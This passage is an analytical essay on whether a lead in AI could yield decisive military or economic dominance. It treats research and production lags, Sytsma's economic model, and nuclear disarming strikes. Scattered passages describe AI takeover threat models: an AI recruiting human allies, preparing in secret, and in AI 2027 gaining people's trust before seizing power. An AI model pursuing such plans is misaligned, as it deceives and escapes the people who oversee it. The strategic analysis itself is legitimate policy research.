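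Size is still a problem for his 30-year estimate, since he based it on the largest states. A project that spends a billion dollars a year makes up about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's people and income when he landed, yet ruled the country three years later. Members of the 2014 reading group had already objected that Cortés had many local allies and that his men brought diseases to which the Mexicans had no immunity. Kokotajlo, joining that discussion years later, replied that an AI could recruit allies too. That is a fair point, but the comparison then depends on how easily an AI could exploit human conflicts, which the 30-year figure does not help to estimate.

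A reader challenged even Kokotajlo's most vivid example of a state with a lead, in which the Germany of 1939 moves to 1910. Germany would have lost the foreign trade that its armed forces depended on. Tsarist Russia could not have supplied the goods that the Soviet Union sold to Germany until 1941. Germany did not have enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish conquering Western Europe, and the factories of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality. The reader expected Europe to fall as fast as German tanks could reach it, but expected the tanks to run out of fuel.

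Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered Western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganized its industry within a year or two and then conquered the world. He later conceded that the reader might be right. The difference in military power would certainly have been huge. Geyer and Tooze (2015) write in *Introduction to Part I* that industrial rearmament between 1931 and 1941 was far larger than the arms race before 1914. But that power came from an industrial system that needed continuous supplies, so the German army might have won its first battles but been unable to hold the territory it took.

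The same problem would affect a company with a large lead in AI alone. Another of Kokotajlo's readers compared such a company to a modern aircraft manufacturer sent back 30 years, which would have excellent designs but no suppliers for many of its materials and parts. The AI company's suppliers and customers would likewise be no more advanced than the rest of the economy.

### The lag that both arguments leave out

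Bostrom and Kokotajlo mainly asked whether the leader would be far enough ahead, and gave much less attention to how long it would need to use its advantage. In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, the rival reaches superintelligence six months after the leader. If the leader needs eight months to disable the rival, that lead is too short unless the leader's continuing progress keeps the rival from responding. Bostrom included a period of secret preparation in his account of how an AI might take over, and recognized that an AI might need laboratory equipment for experiments it could not replace with calculation. But he did not allow for the time these steps would take when he compared takeoff speed with the gaps between projects.

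Kokotajlo divided the required lead by the speed of progress without asking whether everything else would speed up equally. He expected leaks to remain slow because people and institutions would not change. For the same reason, armies might still need years to train and reorganize, and governments might need months to approve the use of a new weapon.

British radar shows how much this could matter. It took about five and a half years to have a strategic effect. With a 30-year lead, a state could have waited that long and had more than 24 years left. If research becomes ten times faster, the supposedly equivalent lead is three years, which would end long before the system was ready. In general, if research speeds up by a factor *k* and building and organizing speed up by a factor *m*, the leader gets its effect before the rival reaches the same level of technology only if

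$$\frac{\text{old lag}}{m}<\frac{\text{old lead}}{k}$$

With radar's lag and a 30-year lead, *m* must be at least about a fifth of *k*. Building and organizing would have to become nearly twice as fast if research became 10 times faster, and about 18 times as fast if research became 100 times faster.

This is a severe test, because the rival would also have to build what it had invented. If both sides build equally slowly, the leader still fields its weapons earlier by the full length of its lead. But it would have only three years' more production than its rival, or four months' more if research were 100 times faster. By contrast, the Germany of 1939 would have arrived in 1910 with the results of nearly 30 more years of building factories and training engineers. So for physical weapons, three years of very fast research do not equal 30 years of industrial progress, even if they produce as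 many new ideas. The rival could also use its existing forces without waiting to copy anything.

Software is the most plausible exception, since a company can copy a finished program as often as its computers allow. An AI that excelled at hacking or persuasion might need no new factories. But Kokotajlo's lobbying company would still have to wait for politicians to change laws and voters to elect new politicians. A reader of his review also argued that AI would eventually have to produce some capability outside software to become a strategic threat.

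Some later writers treat the lag separately. A RAND model of competition between two economies tracks the gap in technology apart from the gaps in hardware and in how intensively each side uses AI. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need another two to five years before it could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If that is roughly right, most of the leads Kokotajlo considered sufficient would be too short to disarm such a rival, unless the leader could keep extending them while it built its weapons.

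## Whether AI shortens the lag: forecasts and models since 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that AI will remove most of the lag. In *Situational Awareness* he predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical advantage over Iraq in 1991. If AI improved fast enough, he thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because the leader might not need to build much. Superhuman hacking could perhaps shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had deployed its AI widely.

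The Gulf War is evidence of what a technical lead is worth after weapons have been produced and fielded, but it provides little evidence of how long production and fielding take. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. It fought with weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained. Before the ground attack, it also spent more than five months moving its forces to the region and then more than five weeks bombing.

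Aschenbrenner acknowledged that "many frictions" could slow things down but did not estimate them. Other researchers have since measured or modeled some of them.

### Research: more ideas than anyone can test

AI already speeds up AI research, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that the company's coding agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

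A standard formula for partly automated work, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much the remaining tasks matter. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If a project consisted only of two-to-four-hour tasks and agents did 46% of them instantly, it would be about 1.9 times faster. At the success rate for serving code, it would be only 1.3 times faster, and a tenfold speed-up would require agents to do 90% of the work. This calculation leaves out the help agents give on tasks they cannot finish alone, so it probably understates the current effect. The success rate doubled in seven months, and if it keeps rising, the speed-up will grow faster than the success rate.

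Gains are smaller in sciences that depend on physical experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists with data on how people use Google's Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, enough for about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week. According to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), about 44% of them saw their main bottleneck shift over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one.

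Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but to check AI's prediction of a protein's function, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Automated laboratories could help, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the existing laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

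The survey recruited scientists through online panels and may have reached too many frequent AI users. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan, who were probably enthusiasts too. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages, and 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Even if they are right, faster reading and writing will not shorten a weapons program that is waiting for a test range. Growing backlogs suggest that generating ideas is no longer the slowest stage in some fields.

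### Production: factories that build factories

If ideas accumulate faster than people can build and test them, AI would have to speed up physical industry as well to shorten the lag. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes how it might do so. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work and build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates that this robot industry could double about once a year with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

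*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, makes a similar case. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, but a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some plants and insects multiply within weeks. A robot economy run by superintelligent AI might start near the car factory's growth rate and move toward that of the insects, if it did not run out of raw materials. To start quickly, the AI would convert existing factories, as the United States converted car plants to make aircraft and tanks in the Second World War.

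Whether a short lead then produces a large advantage depends on how the lead compares with the doubling time. If two rival industries start from the same size and double every *D* months, one that starts *L* months earlier stays ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Doubling time | Leader's industry compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 20 years, like the world economy | 1.02 times as large |
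| 1 year, like Forethought's robot factories | 1.4 times as large |
| 1 month | 64 times as large |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000 times as large |

An industry that doubled every year would transform the world, but it would give a leader with a six-month lead only 41% more robots than its rival. To have ten times as many, the leader would need an industry that doubled in less than two months. Starting size matters too. Situational Awareness itself warned that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If China began with twice as much suitable industry, and both industries doubled every year, the United States would need a one-year lead to match China.

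Even annual doubling would require much faster construction. In 2026 the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma collected estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data center 1.25 to 5.5 years. Robots need chips, so the robot industry could not keep doubling every year for long unless the chip industry did too. AI could improve designs and schedules and get more out of existing plants. But it would have to do much of this with the machines and workers already available, because the robots meant to remove the bottleneck must be made in the same factories.

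*AI 2027* is one of the fastest detailed scenarios, but it still contains a lag of about two and a half years. In the ending in which people lose control, AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027 but does not seize power until mid-2030. In between, it gains people's trust and builds up a robot economy that can survive without them.

### Organization: slow institutions and fast exceptions

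Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the timing of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

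Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption by people and firms, which is slower. They expected adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because users there need evidence that a system is safe and regulators demand it. They cited factory electrification as one example of how long reorganization can take.

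The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks matters for war. Software engineers can run a test a thousand times in an afternoon, but a general can find out whether an AI's campaign plan is good only by fighting. Exercises help, as they did for Fighter Command before 1940, but they take time and need an opponent who behaves realistically. An army with excellent AI could therefore spend months learning which of the AI's recommendations to trust.

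Some organizations will probably move much faster than average. The companies that develop AI are already changing how they work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of coding agents a day. If AI research alone is enough to extend the lead, the leader does not have to wait for hospitals or car makers to adopt its products. Training could also take less time, because a company can copy an AI agent that already knows the job, whereas the RAF had to train each radar plotter separately. A force made up mostly of autonomous drones would need fewer trained people, although their commanders would still have to learn how to use them.

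Kapoor and his co-authors' case is therefore stronger for whole economies than for a single determined laboratory or military unit. A government that considered AI essential to its survival could remove many obstacles that would last for years in peacetime, as Churchill did when Bletchley was short of clerks. It would have more trouble speeding up its own decision to use a new weapon. AI can prepare options and legal reviews overnight, but ministers may want more time if they do not understand how the weapon works or fear how the rival will respond.

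### When a lead grows by itself

All these stages interact, because using AI brings in money and experience that can help build better AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when this process makes an early lead permanent. Sytsma calls such a lead a decisive economic advantage, meaning that it keeps growing and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The claim covers only economic resources, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn them into political or military domination.

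The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following economy. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how much AI they put to work. The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in how much they can run. Sytsma measures each as a logarithm, so zero means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. For the first 3 to 24 months, the leader gets an outside push that widens all three gaps. After the push fades, and while there is plenty of hardware, the gaps in technology and deployment change at the rates

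$$\dot{x}=\lambda_x x+\beta z \qquad\qquad \dot{z}=\rho x+\lambda_z z$$

The λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. A value of −0.14 means that copying and catch-up halve the gap about every five years, while a positive value means that a larger gap grows faster. The term β represents learning by doing, in which a country that uses more AI gains experience that improves its AI. The term ρ represents the reverse effect, in which people find more uses for AI as it improves. A hardware shortage limits how much AI each side can deploy. The hardware gap tends to close by itself at a rate set by λ<sub>h</sub>, but the richer economy can also buy more hardware, at a rate set by μ.

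With enough hardware, an early lead fades if both of these conditions hold:

$$\lambda_x+\lambda_z<0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_x\lambda_z>\beta\rho$$

Otherwise the lead grows. It can do so because better AI directly speeds up the next improvement, which makes λ<sub>x</sub> positive. It can also grow if both gaps would close by themselves, provided that learning and wider use reinforce each other faster than copying erodes them. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the leader can still pull away if

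$$\beta\mu>\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

Scarce hardware can therefore either hold the leader back or protect it. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the lead lasts but stays limited. There, βρ is 0.08 and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is about 0.02, so the lead would grow without limit if hardware were plentiful. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.010 and the other side of the inequality is 0.015, so catch-up keeps the lead limited. In another case, learning is much stronger and the leader reinvests twice as much. The two sides are then 0.09 and 0.02, and the shortage helps the leader because the leader can afford to expand while its rival cannot.

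Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges and followed each run for 20 years. The table gives the share of runs in which the lead eventually fades and the share in which the leader becomes at least 100 times richer within those 20 years.

| Initial push | Lead fades | 100 times richer, fast investment | 100 times richer, slow investment |
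|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer initial push makes extreme outcomes more likely but hardly changes how often the lead fades, which depends on the feedbacks. In the remaining runs, the gap grows so slowly that the leader is, on average, only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the runs where the leader becomes 100 times richer, this takes about ten years on average, even when AI speeds up its own improvement.

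These percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than the likely future. Sytsma drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. A positive λ<sub>x</sub> means that AI feeds its own lead, and in this model it guarantees that the lead will grow. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps, while only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs produced one. If self-reinforcing AI is unlikely, extreme outcomes are therefore much less likely than the table suggests. Sytsma presents the simulations as a map of possibilities and does not claim to forecast.

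The top of the range is also hard to justify. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software progress is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and assumed that automated research would make it four times as fast. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after the rival copies the leader. Together, these assumptions imply that the gap widens at a constant rate of about 0.5 a year. But Sytsma uses this figure as λ<sub>x</sub>, which the model multiplies by the current gap. The two rates match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as its rival's. Beyond that point, the simulated gap widens faster than the original estimate supports.

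Other assumptions affect the results less predictably. The model lets AI replace human labor completely and leaves out alliances and loss of control. It also keeps the strength of each feedback constant. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder to catch up as they fell further behind, the gap could stop growing at some very large size.

### How early must a follower respond?

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt when the leader has become five times richer. In the stronger one, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. In the other, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

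In the runs where AI fed its own improvement, the strongest version of full-stack denial prevented a hundredfold gap only 12% of the time if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer. Where it failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Strong denial at the earliest point tested worked in about 25% of these runs. Without self-reinforcing AI, the same policy succeeded 93% of the time, even when the follower waited until the leader was five times richer. Keeping the leader out of other markets seldom worked in either set of runs.

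Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. His results support this when AI improves itself, but much less in the other runs. In those runs, weak denial at the fivefold gap succeeded 30% of the time and strong denial 93%. Strong denial also worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. The advice to hurry therefore depends on first working out which kind of growth is under way.

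A follower may also be unable to carry out the policy, because denying the leader chips and equipment requires control over something in the leader's supply chain. In 2026 the United States was using such restrictions against China while holding the lead. A follower without that control would have to put more effort into copying, stealing or building up its own hardware, none of which Sytsma tested as a separate policy.

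### From AI superiority to victory

A country can have a richer economy or better AI and still fail to beat its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a chain of steps that can fail at several points. The country must develop AI, deploy it, and gain a specific competitive advantage from it. It also needs a "theory of victory", a plan for using that advantage to get the result it wants despite an adversary's efforts to stop it.

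The third step in the chain can fail because AI may provide only a small advantage, or even do harm. Lohn examines eight types of advantage with examples from fields such as chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity. He expects AI to be decisive in some applications but thinks bottlenecks outside AI and adversaries' countermeasures will limit how many. The leader's advantage may also be too small or too brief to be decisive often.

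A country with a decisive advantage can still fail to achieve its aims. The Harmon committee, for example, did not expect the American war plan of 1949 to make the Soviet government surrender. The bomb was an enormous military advantage, but the plan did not explain how it would end the war on American terms. Lohn sorts plans for using such an advantage into six categories, including cooperation, in which both sides gain; dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will; and denial, in which one side stops the other from reaching its goals. He considers dominance the main American approach to AI and export controls a form of denial. A country that wants only to prevent a rival's victory may need a much shorter lead than one that wants to rule the rival, especially if the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

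*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that whichever country builds AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be impossible.

CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

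- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- political effects that follow from the others.

The fourth could weaken the leading country, and so could the fifth if unemployment or unrest divided that country. Comparing only whose AI is better leaves out these risks and what the lagging country does in the meantime. CNAS recommends that the United States rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If China makes similar plans, the leader may face sabotage and theft before it finishes its AGI.

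CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. The window for using a lead would fall mostly in the third phase. But the phases may blur, because AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. The leader would then have trouble knowing when its lead began or how much was left. Neither Lohn nor CNAS estimates how long any step would take, so their work is more useful for finding possible delays than for measuring them.

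### An illustrative six-month lead

To combine the stages, suppose that a state would need 72 months without AI to develop a new weapon and make it ready to use. AI makes research 10 times as fast, production twice as fast and organization 1.5 times as fast, but does not change how long the government takes to approve the weapon's use.

| Stage | Months without AI | Speed-up | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
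| Research | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Production | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Training and organization | 18 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Permission | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Total, in sequence | 72 | | 32.4 |

Research is ten times faster, but the whole process is only 2.2 times faster. Even instant research would leave 30 months of work. If the state prepares its plans, contracts and staff during research, it can start the other three stages together as soon as the weapon works. The lag after research is then 12 months, set by production and organization.

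Six months is a reasonable lead to test this against. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap between the best proprietary models and models that anyone can download at four to eight months. If the rival can counter the weapon as soon as its own AI catches up, for example by repairing the software the weapon attacks, its counter is ready six months before the leader can strike. The leader could strike first only if production were more than four times faster than without AI, organization were more than three times faster, and permission took less than six months.

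The leader does better if the rival has to build weapons of its own to match it. If the rival also needs 12 months for production and organization after its research, it is ready 18 months after the leader's research ends, which gives the leader a usable window of six months. The same lead is therefore worth nothing if the rival can respond with software and existing forces, and six months if it has to build something new.

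Faster research also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose the state starts production, training and the approval process on the first day of research, before anyone knows the final design. Without AI, research and production would each take 24 months, so the weapon would be ready for use on the day the research ended. With AI, the weapon is ready after 12 months instead of 24, but research ends after 2.4 months. The lag after research therefore grows from zero to 9.6 months, longer than the six-month lead.

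A purely digital attack would avoid most of this delay, and the bottleneck would then be getting permission. If permission took six months, the wait would use up the entire lead, unless the government had decided in advance when it would allow such an attack.

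## Dominance over rivals with nuclear weapons

In Sytsma's model, the extreme outcome is a leader 100 times richer than its rival. The United States and South Korea together are already about 1,000 times richer than North Korea, yet they have little power to make its government give up anything it considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this comparison in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. They argue that even a very large lead in AI would be limited in the same way against a rival with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

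States can still use sanctions, cyberattacks or even limited wars against a rival with a second-strike capability, but disputes between nuclear states depend less on which is stronger than on which will accept the greater risk of nuclear war. Governments will accept enormous risks to protect their territory or their own survival. A state seeking world domination would have to win disputes over these too, so it would first have to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate.

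### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

An attacker would have to disable nearly every weapon at almost the same moment, because any that survived could be fired back. States make this harder by protecting their weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. A sensor that finds submarines doesn't help destroy silos, so the attacker needs several new capabilities at once, and its lag lasts until the last of them is ready.

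Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, wrote in her summary that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the geopolitical stakes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95% would leave 30. If missile defenses then stopped 90% of those, three would still get through.

In general, if a strike destroys a share *p* of *N* warheads and defenses stop a share *d* of the rest, the average number that arrive is *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If each warhead has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that none arrives is

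$$\left[1-(1-p)(1-d)\right]^N$$

For 600 warheads, this gives:

| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 30 | practically zero |
| 95% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

In practice, failures would come in clusters, because a single missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. For the same average number of missed warheads, clustering would give the attacker a better chance of escaping unharmed but make any failure far more damaging.

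How good the odds must be depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the gain *V* from a successful first strike with the damage *D* from a failed one. Leaving out the cost of the attack itself, striking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than

$$\frac{D}{V+D}$$

If failure would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, the attacker needs a chance of success of just over 99%. Even the last row of the table falls short of that.

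Some strategists think the attacker doesn't need near certainty. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By that reasoning, the ability to destroy most of a rival's weapons could make American threats more believable even if it were never used. That might win concessions in a crisis, but a government that could still destroy two American cities would have a strong reason to refuse demands to surrender.

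### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest targets to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks almost all radio waves, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. AI might recognize their faint traces by combining data from many kinds of sensors, but someone would first have to deploy the sensors.

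Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that large satellite constellations and underwater drones could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. After AI had designed them, the leading country would have to manufacture them, launch the satellites and keep the drones running, including in waters where the rival could destroy them. Its navy would then have to learn to turn scattered detections into a continuous track of every submarine. Meanwhile, the rival could use decoys, play recordings of submarine noise, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own sensors and ships can protect them.

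Finding missile trucks may require much less construction. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and better software could search them. Producing the capability would then take little time, and the main delay would be learning whether to trust the results. A rival can cheaply make the results less reliable by hanging netting over roads or building dummy launchers. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help the hiding side too, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

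The Cold War offers a partial precedent. For periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, so the advantage lasted for years. But the navy never tracked the submarines well enough for a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union also had many nuclear weapons on land.

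### Missile defense and its price

An attacker that expects some of its rival's weapons to survive a first strike needs defenses to stop them. These would have to pick out real warheads among decoys and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, within half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy cited an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Building defenses would also take years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls the Trump administration's three-year estimate for its Golden Dome system optimistic, and notes that a rival could use that time to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

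Pimpale mainly argues that AI could reverse the economics of missile defense. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the country adding missiles wins the spending contest, but if the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender wins. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mostly by automating engineering, management and paperwork.

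Pimpale's own evidence suggests a smaller saving. In the accounts of two rocket companies, research and overheads make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach a tenfold cut, the remaining production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale points out that production costs include office work and expensive components made in small numbers, so some further saving is likely. But after a threefold cut, the interceptor in his example would still cost more than three times as much as the missile.

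A leader 100 times richer than its rival could pay that price anyway. It would still need time to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors, and its officers would have to trust a system that had never faced a real attack. The rival could keep its decoys secret and alter its missile tests to mislead anyone training AI on them. It could also develop weapons that missile defenses cannot stop, such as the long-range nuclear torpedo Russia is working on.

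### Attacking the command system

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on the networks that carry this order the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, though also the hardest to assess. This approach requires the least construction. It might not disable the weapons, but delaying the order could give the attacker time to find those it had missed.

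Such a capability would be difficult to keep ready. The attacker would probably need lasting access to some of the rival's best-protected networks, and the rival could remove that access with a routine repair. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. The United States has more than 150 separate systems for nuclear command, and states use different software and radio frequencies so that no single failure disables everything.

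Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it. An attacker would have to know how all such arrangements work, including any that the rival has kept secret.

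### Confidence without a rehearsal

Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Britain's Fighter Command, by contrast, spent two years on interception trials before the Second World War and could practice on passing airliners. If an attacker tried its malware on a rival's actual command network, the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker could build a model of the network, but the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the real one, which is a closely guarded secret. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it firmly enough to attack.

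A statistical rule gives a rough idea of how long it could take to gain this confidence. If a system succeeds in *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A strike that destroys 99% of the warheads, backed by defenses that stop 90% of the rest, lets through one warhead in 1,000. To demonstrate that reliability, the attacker would need about 3,000 successes in a row, which would take nearly six years at ten realistic trials a week. Even then, the chance of escaping all retaliation would be only 55%. AI could run millions of simulated trials in a day, but these would rely on the attacker's beliefs about the enemy's forces, which could be wrong.

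Getting permission to attack could take even longer, or might never happen. American leaders did not launch a preventive attack during the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. A modern government would have to order the use of hundreds or thousands of warheads while relying on an untested system. A successful strike also would not guarantee control of the defeated country. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

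### If AI progress outruns adaptation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open a dangerous gap if AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. The gap would be most dangerous if the rival did not know about it. Rivals would notice a country covering the ocean floor with sensors, but they might not notice if it only got better at analyzing its existing data.

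In *AI and International Security*, published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so that the field makes a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond where planners had expected it to be by the time the class retired. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century.

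The tenfold rate is an assumption chosen to illustrate the problem. The example also compares the attacker's scientific progress with the defender's shipbuilding. Even after a century's worth of progress in sensing, the attacker could not locate submarines until it had built and deployed the sensors, which would also take time. Pruet and colleagues quote a former secretary of the navy, Richard Danzig, who thinks AI's military impact will depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Still, the attacker may have the easier job, because it can replace satellites and drones every few years, while the defender is committed to the same submarines for decades.

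The rival could, however, add decoys, change patrol routes or build more mobile launchers without waiting for a new class of submarine. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* allows two to five years for the leader's preparations. Suppose the rival notices them after one year and needs two more to restore its second-strike capability. A leader that is ready in two years would then have one year in which to attack, while one that takes more than three would have no window.

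Pimpale replies that the leader's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next. The leader may be able to design its answers that quickly, but every change the rival made would also give the leader a new reason to doubt its estimates, and it would have to rebuild its confidence by making more observations of the real forces.

Nuclear weapons may also protect some rivals for longer than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that these weapons mainly give a country more time. China could use that time to strengthen its deterrent with its own AI industry. Russia has very little ability to compete in AI, so it might only delay the point at which its weapons stop protecting it.

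### What rivals could do during the lag

The mildest response to a leader's preparations is to make nuclear forces harder to destroy. A worried state might build more warheads, send its launchers out of their garrisons more often, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch if they lose contact with the capital. Each of these steps protects the state's ability to retaliate but makes an accident more likely. Pimpale thinks states would start taking them before the leader had finished building anything, because believing that their deterrent was in danger would be enough to make them act.

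A rival could also attack the AI program itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that countries cannot safely race to build superintelligence for military advantage. If superintelligence would let one country overcome another's nuclear deterrent, the threatened country has good reason to bomb or hack the project first. It might gamble that a limited attack on data centers and chip factories would lead only to a limited war. The paper cites a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

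Katzke and Futerman think secrecy would not protect a leading project, because it will lose its lead if it leaks and may provoke an attack if it does not. They also think the leader is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage gradually, since rivals would notice and could intervene or catch up. By this reasoning, a longer lag delays the benefits of the technology and gives rivals more time to prevent them.

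*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers. This threat is meant to create stability by deterring states from making such a bid.

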